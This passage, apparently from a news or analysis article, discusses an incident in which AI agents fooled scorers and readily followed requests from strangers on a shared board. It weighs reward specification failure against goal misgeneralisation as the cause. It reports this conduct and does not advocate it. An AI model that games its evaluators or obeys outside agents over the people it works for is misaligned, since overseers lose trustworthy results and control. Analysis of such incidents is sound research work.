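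The answer would help determine whether correcting the rewards is enough. If training had rewarded agents for fooling scorers, the incident would partly reflect a specification failure. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If the rewards for that were correct, the agents' readiness to follow requests from strangers on the board could instead be goal misgeneralisation. The July transcripts are compatible with either explanation, or both.
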